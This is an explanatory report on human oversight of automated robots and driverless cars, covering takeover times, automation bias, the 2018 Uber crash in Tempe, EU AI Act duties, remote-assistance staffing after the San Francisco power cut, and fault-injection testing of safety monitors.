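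Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier reviews that judged less than 7 s too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 s adequate. Ten seconds is also a reasonable provisional limit for the warehouse. If a hazard can cause harm sooner than that, automatic protection should be enough on its own. For a robot moving at 1.5 m/s, a supervisor who needs 10 s would have to recognise the danger from 16 m away, which is farther than most aisles allow.

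| Situation | Time for a human decision | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| A person stands 4 m ahead | 2 s | Automatic braking |
| A box will fall in 4 s and takes 3 s to set down | 1 s | Automatic lowering |
| An obstacle blocks the aisle 9 m ahead | 5 s | The robot stops by itself, then asks |
| A parked robot holds a request for a box with a hazard label | As long as needed | Supervisor |
| The same grasp has failed on three shifts | Hours or days | Supervisor and engineer |

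People near the robot should still have a stop button, because they sometimes notice what every sensor has missed. But the designer shouldn't count on them when deciding how reliable the automatic protection has to be.

In the last two situations, human judgement adds something that faster software wouldn't. The supervisor can phone the warehouse that packed the box, or find out that a supplier has changed the cardboard. The robot can also wait safely for the answer.

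### Why attention fades

Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring because they can't stay vigilant. If the warehouse robot needs help on one trip in 500, a supervisor who watches every trip will learn from the other 499 that looking away has no consequences.

Over-reliance grows as a system becomes more reliable. Sterz and colleagues describe automation bias, in which people use a machine's output instead of looking for information themselves. They point out that it is rational to turn to other work when the machine is reliable. After a long period without bad consequences, people can slip into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

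False alarms have a similar effect. When failures are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if the monitor is fairly accurate. In the earlier example with a 1% failure rate, about 8% of alarms were right. Suppose checking an alarm takes two minutes and recovering from a dropped box takes ten. Even if every check that finds a real fault prevents a drop, a two-minute check prevents only about 0.8 minutes of recovery work on average, so a supervisor who wants to save time should ignore the alarms. Checking saves time only if more than 2/10, or 20%, of alarms are right.

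Ignoring alarms may be harmless when the only risk is a dropped box, but operators who get into the habit may also ignore an alarm about a person, especially if both alarms sound the same. Designers should give alarms about people a distinct signal and let automatic protection respond to them first.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better automation can make the remaining human job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the ones they don't know how to automate. Those people then do the ordinary work less often and lose the skill they need for the difficult cases.

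Suppose the warehouse's workers used to steer the robots by hand for several hours a day. The new software handles all but the worst jams, so each worker now steers for a few minutes a month. When a robot is wedged between two shelves with its arm extended, the worker has a harder steering task than before and less recent practice, and also has to find out how the robot got there.

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. And if a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than people, an operator can't check in real time that each decision is right. Sterz and colleagues point out that companies often introduce AI to overcome human weaknesses and then have the same humans supervise it.

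Gaube and colleagues cite several more recent studies that fit the argument about lost skill, including an observational one by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy. An observational study can't rule out other causes, and colonoscopy differs a good deal from steering a robot. But people get worse at most things they stop doing, whatever type of machine takes over the task.

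The argument implies that the savings from automation are smaller than they look, because the company has to pay for practice that the work used to provide. It doesn't imply that less automation is safer, since a warehouse with manually driven robots might have many more collisions.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. This account follows the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

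The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and the software and take control in an emergency. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, on its second lap of a fixed route, when a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road in front of it.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
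| About 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 s | The software detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle, later as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.2 s | The software determines that a collision is imminent and that avoiding it would exceed its braking limits |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer left |
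| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The software tracked the pedestrian until the impact but never predicted her path correctly. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard if braking could soften a crash but not prevent it. The design then relied on the operator, who would have had 1.2 s to respond. This is about half the average urgent takeover time, so even a driver who was waiting for a takeover request would usually have been too late.

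The NTSB concluded that Uber's operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been attentive. But Uber's design depended on her detecting the system's errors herself, which Gaube and colleagues treat as more demanding than taking over when a system reaches its limit.

Several of the six conditions were in place. The operator had the authority to intervene, and the car had no mechanical fault. The NTSB also ruled out her licence, her experience, her knowledge of the system, fatigue and substance use as factors. What was missing was anything that would keep her attention on the road or protect the pedestrian if it lapsed:

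- Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving, without fully replacing them.
- It had removed the second operator from its test cars, less than five months before the crash according to Fortune (2019), while Cruise and some others used two.
- A camera recorded the operator, but the company rarely checked such recordings.

The NTSB named the probable cause as the failure to monitor the road by the operator, who was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

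Uber later made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving, restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Fortune reported that Uber also told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, the car could have avoided the crash without anyone's help.

### Holding the operator responsible

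Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

There is a good case for holding her responsible, because she had working controls, knew what her job was and would probably have had time to act. Under the definition Sterz and colleagues use, people are morally responsible for a risk if they have causal power over it, sufficient knowledge and self-control. Boredom can make anyone's mind wander, but she chose to start a television show. Expecting to answer for their conduct may also make people more attentive.

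The first argument against blaming the operator is that her failure was predictable. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, a risk that Uber had neither properly recognised nor guarded against. The researcher M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If the operator takes all the blame, the company has less reason to change the job.

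Accountability can also discourage necessary interventions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to file a report each time they override a system may avoid overriding it when they doubt they can justify doing so. If a warehouse investigates every unnecessary stop but never investigates failures to stop a robot when needed, its supervisors will learn to wait before intervening.

Sterz and colleagues allow several parties to be responsible for the same risk, which fits this case. The operator was responsible for having watched the show, and Uber for having let a pedestrian's life depend on one person's uninterrupted attention. One party's responsibility does not reduce the other's by a fixed amount.

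This definition equates effective oversight with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If a job is so monotonous that no ordinary person could stay attentive, the operator isn't responsible for a lapse and so wasn't an effective safeguard. The company can't count on such an operator in its safety case and should itself expect to answer for the accident.

### Testing the usual remedies

Training can help people take over faster. In the driving studies, people took over about 1.0 s sooner the second time than the first, and the warehouse robot travels 1.5 m in that time. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that practice with deliberate errors helps people recognise errors later, though they note that such benefits are inconsistent across studies. Training does little for attention. The Tempe operator knew the system well enough, so more training on how it worked would probably not have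 prevented the pedestrian's death.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. The warehouse could have each supervisor steer a robot through a blocked aisle once a shift. Such practice preserves ordinary skill, but it can't prepare people for faults that nobody has anticipated.

*Attention monitoring* might have helped in the Tempe crash. A camera-based alarm set to sound after the operator had looked away for 2 s would have gone off about 4 s before the impact. That is longer than the average urgent takeover time of 2.25 s, though she would still have had to recognise the pedestrian in the dark. Such a system has to act immediately, because recordings that nobody watches can't prevent a crash. It also measures only where the eyes point, so it can miss a supervisor who is looking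 at the screen but thinking about something else.

Better displays and alarms can shorten response times. Drivers who received a sound or vibration took over about 1.4 s sooner than those who received only a visual signal, although each comparison rests on at most five studies. Handheld devices slowed people by about 1.3 s, so keeping phones out of the control room may help as much as a new alarm. Explanations of what the software is doing are less dependable, and Gaube and colleagues conclude that such explanations don't guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention.

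A display can even lead a company to weaken its safeguards. Uber installed a tablet that simplified monitoring, but the NTSB found that removing the second operator increased the demands on the remaining one.

*Rotating tasks* limits how long anyone has to concentrate. If each person watches for half an hour, an eight-hour shift needs 15 changes, each with a proper handover. Rotation helps more with tiredness than with the belief that nothing will happen. It would probably not have helped in Tempe, where the operator had placed her phone by the console at the start of the trip and the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes.

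All four remedies leave the person watching for a rare event. Replacing continuous watching with specific decisions is a larger improvement. Instead of following every trip on a screen, the warehouse supervisor could handle parked robots that need a decision, approve boxes with hazard labels and investigate repeated failures. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues with research on job design, and suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes one of them, fitting intentions, more likely.

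People who are asked to approve requests can start to approve everything. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets that reward quick acceptance make this worse. The system can counter this by showing the supervisor the box and its label first, and the planner's recommendation only after the supervisor has made a provisional decision. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which thinking first partly reduced the influence of the machine's answer, although people liked the system less.

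Supervisors also need backing from the organisation. Herrmann argues that employers have to prepare and encourage people to intervene, not just permit them to. In the warehouse, that could mean thanking a supervisor for a stop that turned out to be unnecessary but was reasonable at the time.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns some of these conditions into legal duties. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must build suitable measures into the system or identify measures that the organisation using it can take.

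As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The two articles cover understanding, permission and working controls fairly directly, but address time and sustained attention much less. Making supervisors aware of automation bias is also a weak measure, because knowing about a bias doesn't remove it.

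#### When it applies to robots

These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as managing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, a robot counted as high-risk if its AI was a safety component and machinery law required an outside body to assess the robot. Software that assigns tasks to warehouse staff could count as high-risk separately, because it manages workers. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 14, which covers human oversight, doesn't apply to them directly.

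During the negotiations over the amendments, some lawmakers wanted only machinery law to apply to AI in machinery. A robot manufacturer therefore has to check whether Article 14 applies directly to the machine under the amended text. If it doesn't, the Machinery Regulation still has requirements on stopping and supervision.

#### The objection that oversight legitimises unsafe systems

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, has criticised policies that require human oversight because people often can't do the oversight they are assigned. A company can still point to a supervisor as proof of safety, and regulators may accept a system they would otherwise have rejected. Gaube and colleagues also worry that oversight can create an illusion of control. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green wants evidence that people can oversee a given system before a law relies on them to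 do so.

A defender of Article 14 can reply that it requires *effective* oversight, which Sterz and colleagues read as a minimum level that the measures must reach. On that reading, a robot would fail if its only protection for people were a supervisor with two seconds to react, however good its stop button was. The manufacturer would have to add automatic braking or keep people out of the aisle.

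Which side is right depends largely on how authorities enforce the article. If they accept a job description and a training certificate, Green's objection holds. If they ask to see ordinary supervisors detect and stop realistic failures in time, the duty could expose systems that nobody can oversee. Gaube and colleagues warn that compliance is hard to test because the criteria are hard to measure, though for physical hazards, at least, both the time available to intervene and the time people need can be measured.

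## Staffing remote supervision of a fleet

One person can answer questions from many parked robots, provided the answers arrive soon enough. A company with a fleet has to decide what its remote staff may do, how many to keep on duty, and what the vehicles do while waiting for an answer. Most of the public evidence concerns driverless cars, because American politicians and regulators have questioned the companies that run them.

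### What remote staff may do

In remote assistance, a person at another location answers questions or proposes a path while the vehicle's own software keeps driving. In remote driving, the remote person controls the vehicle's motion directly. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies, and his office later published their replies.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, sets the strictest limits on remote intervention. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that its trucks accept no remote control of steering, braking or acceleration, and that they follow a remote suggestion only if they find a safe way to do so. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox describe much the same limits.

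Waymo's assistants work from a common pool instead of watching particular cars. According to Waymo's letter, when a car sends a question, the system passes it to a free assistant with the right certification, who usually answers within seconds and then returns to the pool. The tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the answer. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter the path.

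Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Tesla's letter says that staff can take control only at 2 mph or less, and that the car then limits the speed to 10 mph. Another passage allows direct control only from a standstill, so the exact rule is unclear.

Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained employee can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to leave a lane on a fast road. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

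The speed limits are low to compensate for delay. Suppose the video takes 0.25 s to reach a remote driver, who needs 1 s to react, and the command takes another 0.25 s to return. At 10 mph the car travels 6.7 m before it starts to brake, and at 2 mph it travels 1.3 m. Remote driving also needs one person for each moving car, whereas an assistant can serve dozens of cars in turn.

### Location, delay and training

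Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) combines the letters with later answers from the companies. The table shows some of what they disclosed:

| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way delay | Work and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | 12-hour shifts; at least five years' driving history |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
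| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | About 60 days of training |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Regular drug tests |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | About 7.5 hours of active work a shift |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | Separate certification for each type of request; retraining every six months |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | Supervisors monitor performance in real time |

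About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo argues that distance matters less than the network, since its American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Markey's office replies that the overseas delay is two-thirds higher. Both are right about the figures, but the extra 0.1 s adds little to an answer that takes seconds. The office cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Delay therefore matters most for Tesla, which gave no figure.

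Markey's office also objects that the assistants in the Philippines hold local driving licences instead of American ones. Waymo says it trains them in the road rules of the places they serve, and that only a US-based team handles collisions and other complex events. Neither side offers evidence comparing how often the two groups make mistakes.

After a collision, Waymo's cars pull over whether or not a remote person confirms the move. Similar behaviour led the Cruise car to drag a pedestrian, so the safety of pulling over depends on whether the car can rule out that someone is underneath.

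### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide "at any given time", including the team for complex events, for a fleet of 3,000. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employs 70 remote operators, which must be too low. Keeping 70 posts filled around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week, or about 300 people working 40 hours each, before accounting for holidays and training.

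Dividing the two numbers gives 43 cars for each assistant on duty, though some of the 3,000 cars are always charging or parked. Waymo treats the actual ratio as confidential. It declined to give the ratio to city supervisors in March 2026, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026).

The ratio is of little use without the number of requests, which all seven companies refused to disclose. Waymo calls the raw number immaterial because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. That is a fair reason not to use the number to measure how well the cars drive, but judging whether 70 assistants are enough requires knowing how many requests assistants still have to answer and how long each one takes.

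Waymo and May Mobility also withheld details of their internal operating policies and of incidents involving remote assistance. Tesla skipped the questions on those subjects. Only Motional stated that remote assistance had not contributed to any crash or near miss.

Published safety statistics don't establish how often operators intervene. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a 2021 Reuters report in which an anonymous former Waymo operator recalled intervening about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements, cases in which the automation is switched off during testing, over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two figures may count different things, so neither can substitute for the other.

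### How many assistants a fleet needs

The calculation starts from three numbers: how often requests arrive, how long each takes, and how long a vehicle can safely wait. If λ requests arrive each minute and each takes h minutes, the average number of busy assistants is

a = λ·h

If each of 3,000 vehicles requests help once an hour and each request takes one minute, then 50 requests arrive each minute and keep 50 assistants busy. These figures are illustrative, since Waymo doesn't publish its own.

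Having exactly 50 assistants would not be enough, because requests arrive unevenly. Time lost in a quiet minute can't be recovered in a busy one, so the queue would keep growing. For n assistants, a standard result from telephone engineering called the Erlang C formula gives the share of requests that have to wait:

C = B/(1 − (a/n)(1 − B)), where B = (aⁿ/n!)/(1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ/n!)

The share that waits longer than t minutes is C·e^(−(n − a)t/h). Both formulas assume that requests arrive independently and that handling times vary randomly around their average. For a load of 50, they give:

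| Assistants on duty | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Requests that wait over 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 96% | 70% | 50% |
| 55 | 91% | 38% | 17% |
| 60 | 83% | 12% | 2% |
| 70 | 71% | 0.5% | 0.02% |

Which row is good enough depends on how long a robot can wait for help. A parked warehouse robot with a hazard label to check can wait ten minutes, so 52 assistants might be enough. A car blocking a junction needs help sooner, so 60 would be a more sensible minimum. With 70, the service looks almost perfect, and a manager might be tempted to cut the 20 people who seem idle.

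#### A fourfold surge

If each vehicle suddenly sends four requests an hour, 200 requests arrive each minute. The 70 assistants can answer 70 a minute, so the queue initially grows by 130 a minute.

The queue grows more slowly over time because waiting vehicles don't send new requests. It levels off when 1,050 vehicles are still moving, because they send 70 requests a minute, as many as the assistants can handle. If vehicles have to stop while they wait, the other 1,950 are stationary. A new request then takes about 27 minutes to reach an assistant. Even if the surge ends after ten minutes, about 900 vehicles are already in the queue, and clearing it takes another half-hour.

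One hour with 200 requests a minute barely changes the average for a 30-day month, raising it from 50 requests a minute to 50.2. The Erlang formula doesn't account for such surges either, because it assumes that vehicles run into difficulty independently of one another. Under that assumption, the number of requests in a given minute typically falls within about seven of the average, so 200 would practically never occur by chance. A surge like this happens when a power cut, a storm or a faulty software update affects many vehicles at once.

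Keeping more than 200 assistants on duty for such an hour would be expensive, and most of them would usually be idle. A company can instead reduce the demand, for example by having one assistant confirm a power cut for 800 cars at once. This takes one minute, whereas answering 800 separate requests would occupy all 70 assistants for more than 11 minutes. However, if the shared answer is wrong, it reaches all 800 cars.

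Zoox says in its letter that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more staff or moves work to another centre. Reducing the fleet works only if the company acts early, because a car already waiting in traffic can't simply leave service.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and the resulting delays added to the congestion.

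Waymo's Chinmay Jain testified at a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars handled the early part of the outage well, according to The Voice of San Francisco. As the blackout continued into the evening, more of them requested checks and the remote team fell behind.

KQED reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis were unable to move for at least two minutes. Only 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so the figure probably counts some cars more than once.

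The illustrative rates above suggest that the team is easily overloaded. If the 2,171 cars outside the blackout in a fleet of 3,000 each asked once an hour, they would use 36 of the 70 answers available each minute. The 829 cars in the blackout would use up the rest if each asked once every 24 minutes. A car may pass several dark signals in that time, so it would reach that rate by asking at only a small share of them.

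#### How much the phone network contributed

The cause of the delay is less certain than Waymo's later account suggests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks. In an early statement quoted by LightSource, Waymo attributed some of the delay to the outage's effect on local connectivity, but its later explanation mentions only the spike in requests. Both could have played a part, since a poor connection makes each request take longer. No independent investigation has published how much of the delay each caused.

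Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. The cars' software also contributed, because it generated the requests and made the cars wait in traffic for answers. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation check out of caution when its fleet was small, but the check, which was harmless with a few dozen cars, became a hazard with hundreds.

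The cars also blocked one another. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, writes for Stanford CIS that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival could spend an hour on cars that can't move because the one in front is still waiting for help.

#### Effects on emergency services

At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at a substation. Staff or tow trucks had to retrieve about 60 cars, and first responders moved two.

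Emergency workers couldn't get through to Waymo by phone either. The city's dispatchers called its emergency line 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the supervisors that the same surge had delayed its responses to both the cars' requests and the emergency calls. An emergency line should have its own staff, because people need it most when the cars need help.

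Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over. It has since improved its staffing for major incidents and given the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they send fewer requests at dark signals. According to SFCTA, Waymo also now sorts problems by priority. The outage information addresses the backlog most directly because it reduces the number of requests, but it helps only during power cuts. In an earthquake or flood, each car could send a different request.

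### The Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco again, after a fireworks display. More than 30 were stuck in the event's only parking area and blocked parking for hours, according to KQED (2026). ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026), which relays NBC News, attributes the stoppage to heavy traffic and unplanned road closures. Some cars ran out of power and needed towing. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) also reports gridlock and flat batteries.

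None of these accounts mentions a backlog of remote requests like the one in December. But the vehicles' problems were again linked, because the same traffic drained many batteries at about the same time. More remote assistants would have helped little, since they cannot charge or tow a car remotely.

The company also needs a recovery team large enough to handle many vehicles failing at once. If 30 cars need towing, five trucks are available and each job takes 40 minutes, clearing all the cars takes four hours. The company can avoid some of this work by sending cars to charge before a large event and keeping them out of areas with only one exit.

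### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote assistant can also answer promptly but incorrectly. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The investigators found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

Markey's office argues that this casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the assistant had an American licence or saw an outdated picture. Both are reasonable questions, but the finding the office cites doesn't establish that a missing licence or an outdated picture was the cause.

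Letting the car reject remote advice protects better against a bad path than against a wrong answer. The car can check a proposed path against its own sensor data and reject one that would hit a cyclist it has detected. But when a person answers a question that the car couldn't resolve itself, the car often has nothing reliable to check the answer against.

A second opinion helps most with questions of this kind, but two assistants who see the same blurred video can easily make the same mistake. Asking a second assistant also doubles the workload, so it makes sense only when a mistake could injure someone and the car can wait safely.

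### How many robots one person can manage

Research on human–robot interaction calls this number *fan-out*. A common estimate from the work of Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and colleagues in the early 2000s is

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

NT, the neglect time, measures the robot's neglect tolerance. IT, the interaction time, is how long the robot then needs a person. If the warehouse robot works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 10, because the other nine robots can work while the supervisor helps one.

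The estimate assumes that the robots' requests never overlap. If requests arrive at random times, a supervisor with ten robots is busy 83% of the time, and each request waits two minutes on average. With five robots, the average wait is about half a minute. A formula by Mary Cummings and colleagues therefore adds waiting time to the interaction time. If a robot loses half a minute per request while the supervisor works out what is happening, the fan-out falls from 10 to 9/1.5 + 1 = 7.

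Sharing supervisors reduces the wait much further. If ten supervisors serve 50 robots together, the average wait is less than a second, although each supervisor is still busy only about half the time. But the supervisor who answers may know nothing about the robot or its previous request, so each request must include the same kind of information as a handover offer.

Fan-out also describes only routine work. A supervisor who can manage ten robots on an ordinary day may manage only one when a blocked aisle forces them to steer a robot carefully by hand.

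### Robots that decide when to ask

The number of requests for help depends partly on how unsure a robot has to be before it asks. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) sets this threshold with conformal prediction, the statistical method also used to set alarm thresholds.

In one of its examples, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. A language model lists possible actions and gives each a score. The robot discards every action that scores below a threshold. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks. Suppose the plastic bowl scores 0.55, the metal one 0.40, and the threshold is 0.2. Both remain, so the robot asks which bowl to use.

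The designer sets the threshold using earlier tasks with known answers. To keep the right action among those that remain in 95% of new tasks instead of 85%, the designer must lower the threshold. More actions then remain, so the robot asks for help more often. Before the robots enter service, the designer can therefore choose between more mistakes and more staff.

The guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the earlier ones, which they do not in a citywide blackout. It also assumes that the person chooses correctly, and the Waymo assistant in the school bus case did not.

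When several robots need help at once, the system also has to choose which to help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to make this choice with 100 simulated robots that learned from the help they received. Its best method achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the methods it was compared with. The size of the gain depends on those comparisons and on the simulation, but the result suggests that a company should improve how it prioritizes robots before it hires more people.

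Operators' answers can reduce future requests if developers use them to train the robots. Motional reports in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now cause about 6%, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These percentages are shares of all remote interactions, so they don't show how much the total fell.

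A long queue of requests delays the supervisor's answer. The robot should have a fallback that needs no answer, such as a detour or a safe place to pull over, and use it once the expected wait exceeds a set limit, rather than guess at a question of safety.

### Legal duties

Germany has regulated the role in the most detail. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has required vehicles with an autonomous driving function to have a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can switch the function off and approve manoeuvres from a distance. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it goes into a minimum-risk condition and proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor assesses before approving. The supervisor must also contact the passengers when the car has stopped in this way.

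The technical supervisor's role is therefore a form of remote assistance, and Germany has regulated remote driving separately since December 2025. A 2022 implementing regulation required technical supervisors to have an engineering degree or a comparable technical qualification, far more than the driving licence and company training that most American firms describe. Technical training should help supervisors deal with faults, but it is less obviously useful for tasks such as recognising a school bus.

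The *EU Machinery Regulation* applies from 20 January 2027 and covers robots such as the one in the warehouse. It requires a supervisor for autonomous mobile machinery, who may start or stop the machine, or move it to a safe position, only while able to see its working area, directly or through cameras. The machine must not operate if the supervisory function is not active, so one failed control room could stop a whole fleet. A warehouse would need a second control station, and aisles that stay passable when every robot has stopped.

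Neither the German act nor the EU regulation sets how many machines one person may supervise. A company has to show that its staff can perform their duties, but it can largely choose the request rate and tolerable wait itself.

Under a 2024 law, AB 1777, *California* has required companies since 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders reach a human within 30 seconds. The 53-minute wait in December was more than 100 times as long. The limit applies to calls from first responders, not to requests for help from cars. Officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an emergency area, and the company must direct its cars to do so within two minutes. State rules also cover training for remote staff, and Nuro says in its letter that the California Department of Motor Vehicles reviews the company's remote assistants in the state and adds them to Nuro's permits.

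Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law. A 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially and to give emergency services a plan that explains how to reach a support specialist whenever the vehicles are operating. California's rule is easier to enforce because anyone can check compliance by timing a phone call.

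The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2026) announced that he had asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and was preparing a bill covering the location and qualifications of remote staff, network delay, and reporting. Reporting could reveal how often cars need help. But a limit on network delay would save only tenths of a second, and the cars in San Francisco waited for minutes because nobody was free to answer. A limit on how long a car may block traffic while it waits would address that failure more directly, and companies could meet it with more staff, fewer requests for help or better places to stop.

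## Testing the arrangement and keeping it valid

Most of the arrangement matters only after something else has failed, so a month of uneventful deliveries barely tests the warehouse robot's fallback controller, its monitor or the supervisor's stop button. Engineers therefore use *fault injection*, in which they cause a fault on purpose and follow what happens until the robot reaches its final state.

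### Injecting faults

Each test needs a criterion for failure before it starts. For the warehouse robot, the earlier calculations supply most of them, and the time limit in the last row is a new illustrative value:

| Injected fault | What to measure | The test fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor: the laser scanner stops updating | Time from the last reading to the start of the stop | It exceeds 0.75 s |
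| Timing: scanner readings arrive 0.3 s late | Age of the data behind each motion command | The robot keeps driving at full speed on data older than 0.2 s |
| Network: the connection drops while the robot drives itself | Speed, and response to new tasks | The robot is still above 0.5 m/s after 1.8 s, or accepts a new task |
| Main controller: it commands full speed towards a walking dummy | Gap when the fallback controller takes over, and smallest gap | The takeover comes at less than 2.69 m, or the robot touches the dummy |
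| Monitor: an engineer kills its program | Time to standstill | The robot still moves after 1.5 s, or can restart without a monitor |

Other people should be able to repeat a test, so *EAST* (2026), which describes fault injection in digital copies of robots, specifies the type of hazard, the injection method, its exact settings and the random seeds. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes how, in ROS 2, a small program between the scanner and the software that reads it can corrupt, delay or drop messages. *FaultGene* (2026) injects faults at a lower level by flipping single bits in the processors that run a car's driving software. Timing also matters, because a loose joint is more dangerous when the arm is holding a box high than when it is folded. The test framework in *Failing Gracefully* (2026) can trigger a fault at any point in a movement.

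The engineer also has to check that the injected fault matches the one requested. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) tried to delay a simulated robot arm's view of the scene by about 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 s. Joy reports that the simulator had stored only half a second of history, so the delay was 0.5 s every time and the three severity levels were the same test. A tester who recorded only the requested delay would have concluded that the arm tolerates a 1.5 s delay.

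#### Testing the monitor itself

A monitor can handle one type of bad input well and miss another completely. *AgriSense* (2026) reports tests on software for a simulated greenhouse robot. Its input check rejected all 52 cases of missing, outdated or unsynchronised data, but accepted all 64 inputs with extreme values or values that weren't finite numbers. On the warehouse robot, such a value could keep the monitor from triggering. In most programming languages, the test "is the gap less than 2.69 m?" returns "no" if the gap is "not a number", so the monitor would treat a broken reading as an empty aisle.

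Killing the monitor's program shows only how the robot responds when the monitor fails completely. Engineers should also make the monitor run slowly and feed it old readings with new timestamps, which would pass a simple age check. They need an empty aisle, a soft dummy and a separate hardware stop for these tests, because the tests remove the protection they normally rely on.

The test equipment can also be wrong. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021) gives the example of a simulator that misrepresents friction. If the simulated grip between the wheels and the floor is too high, every simulated stopping distance will be too short.

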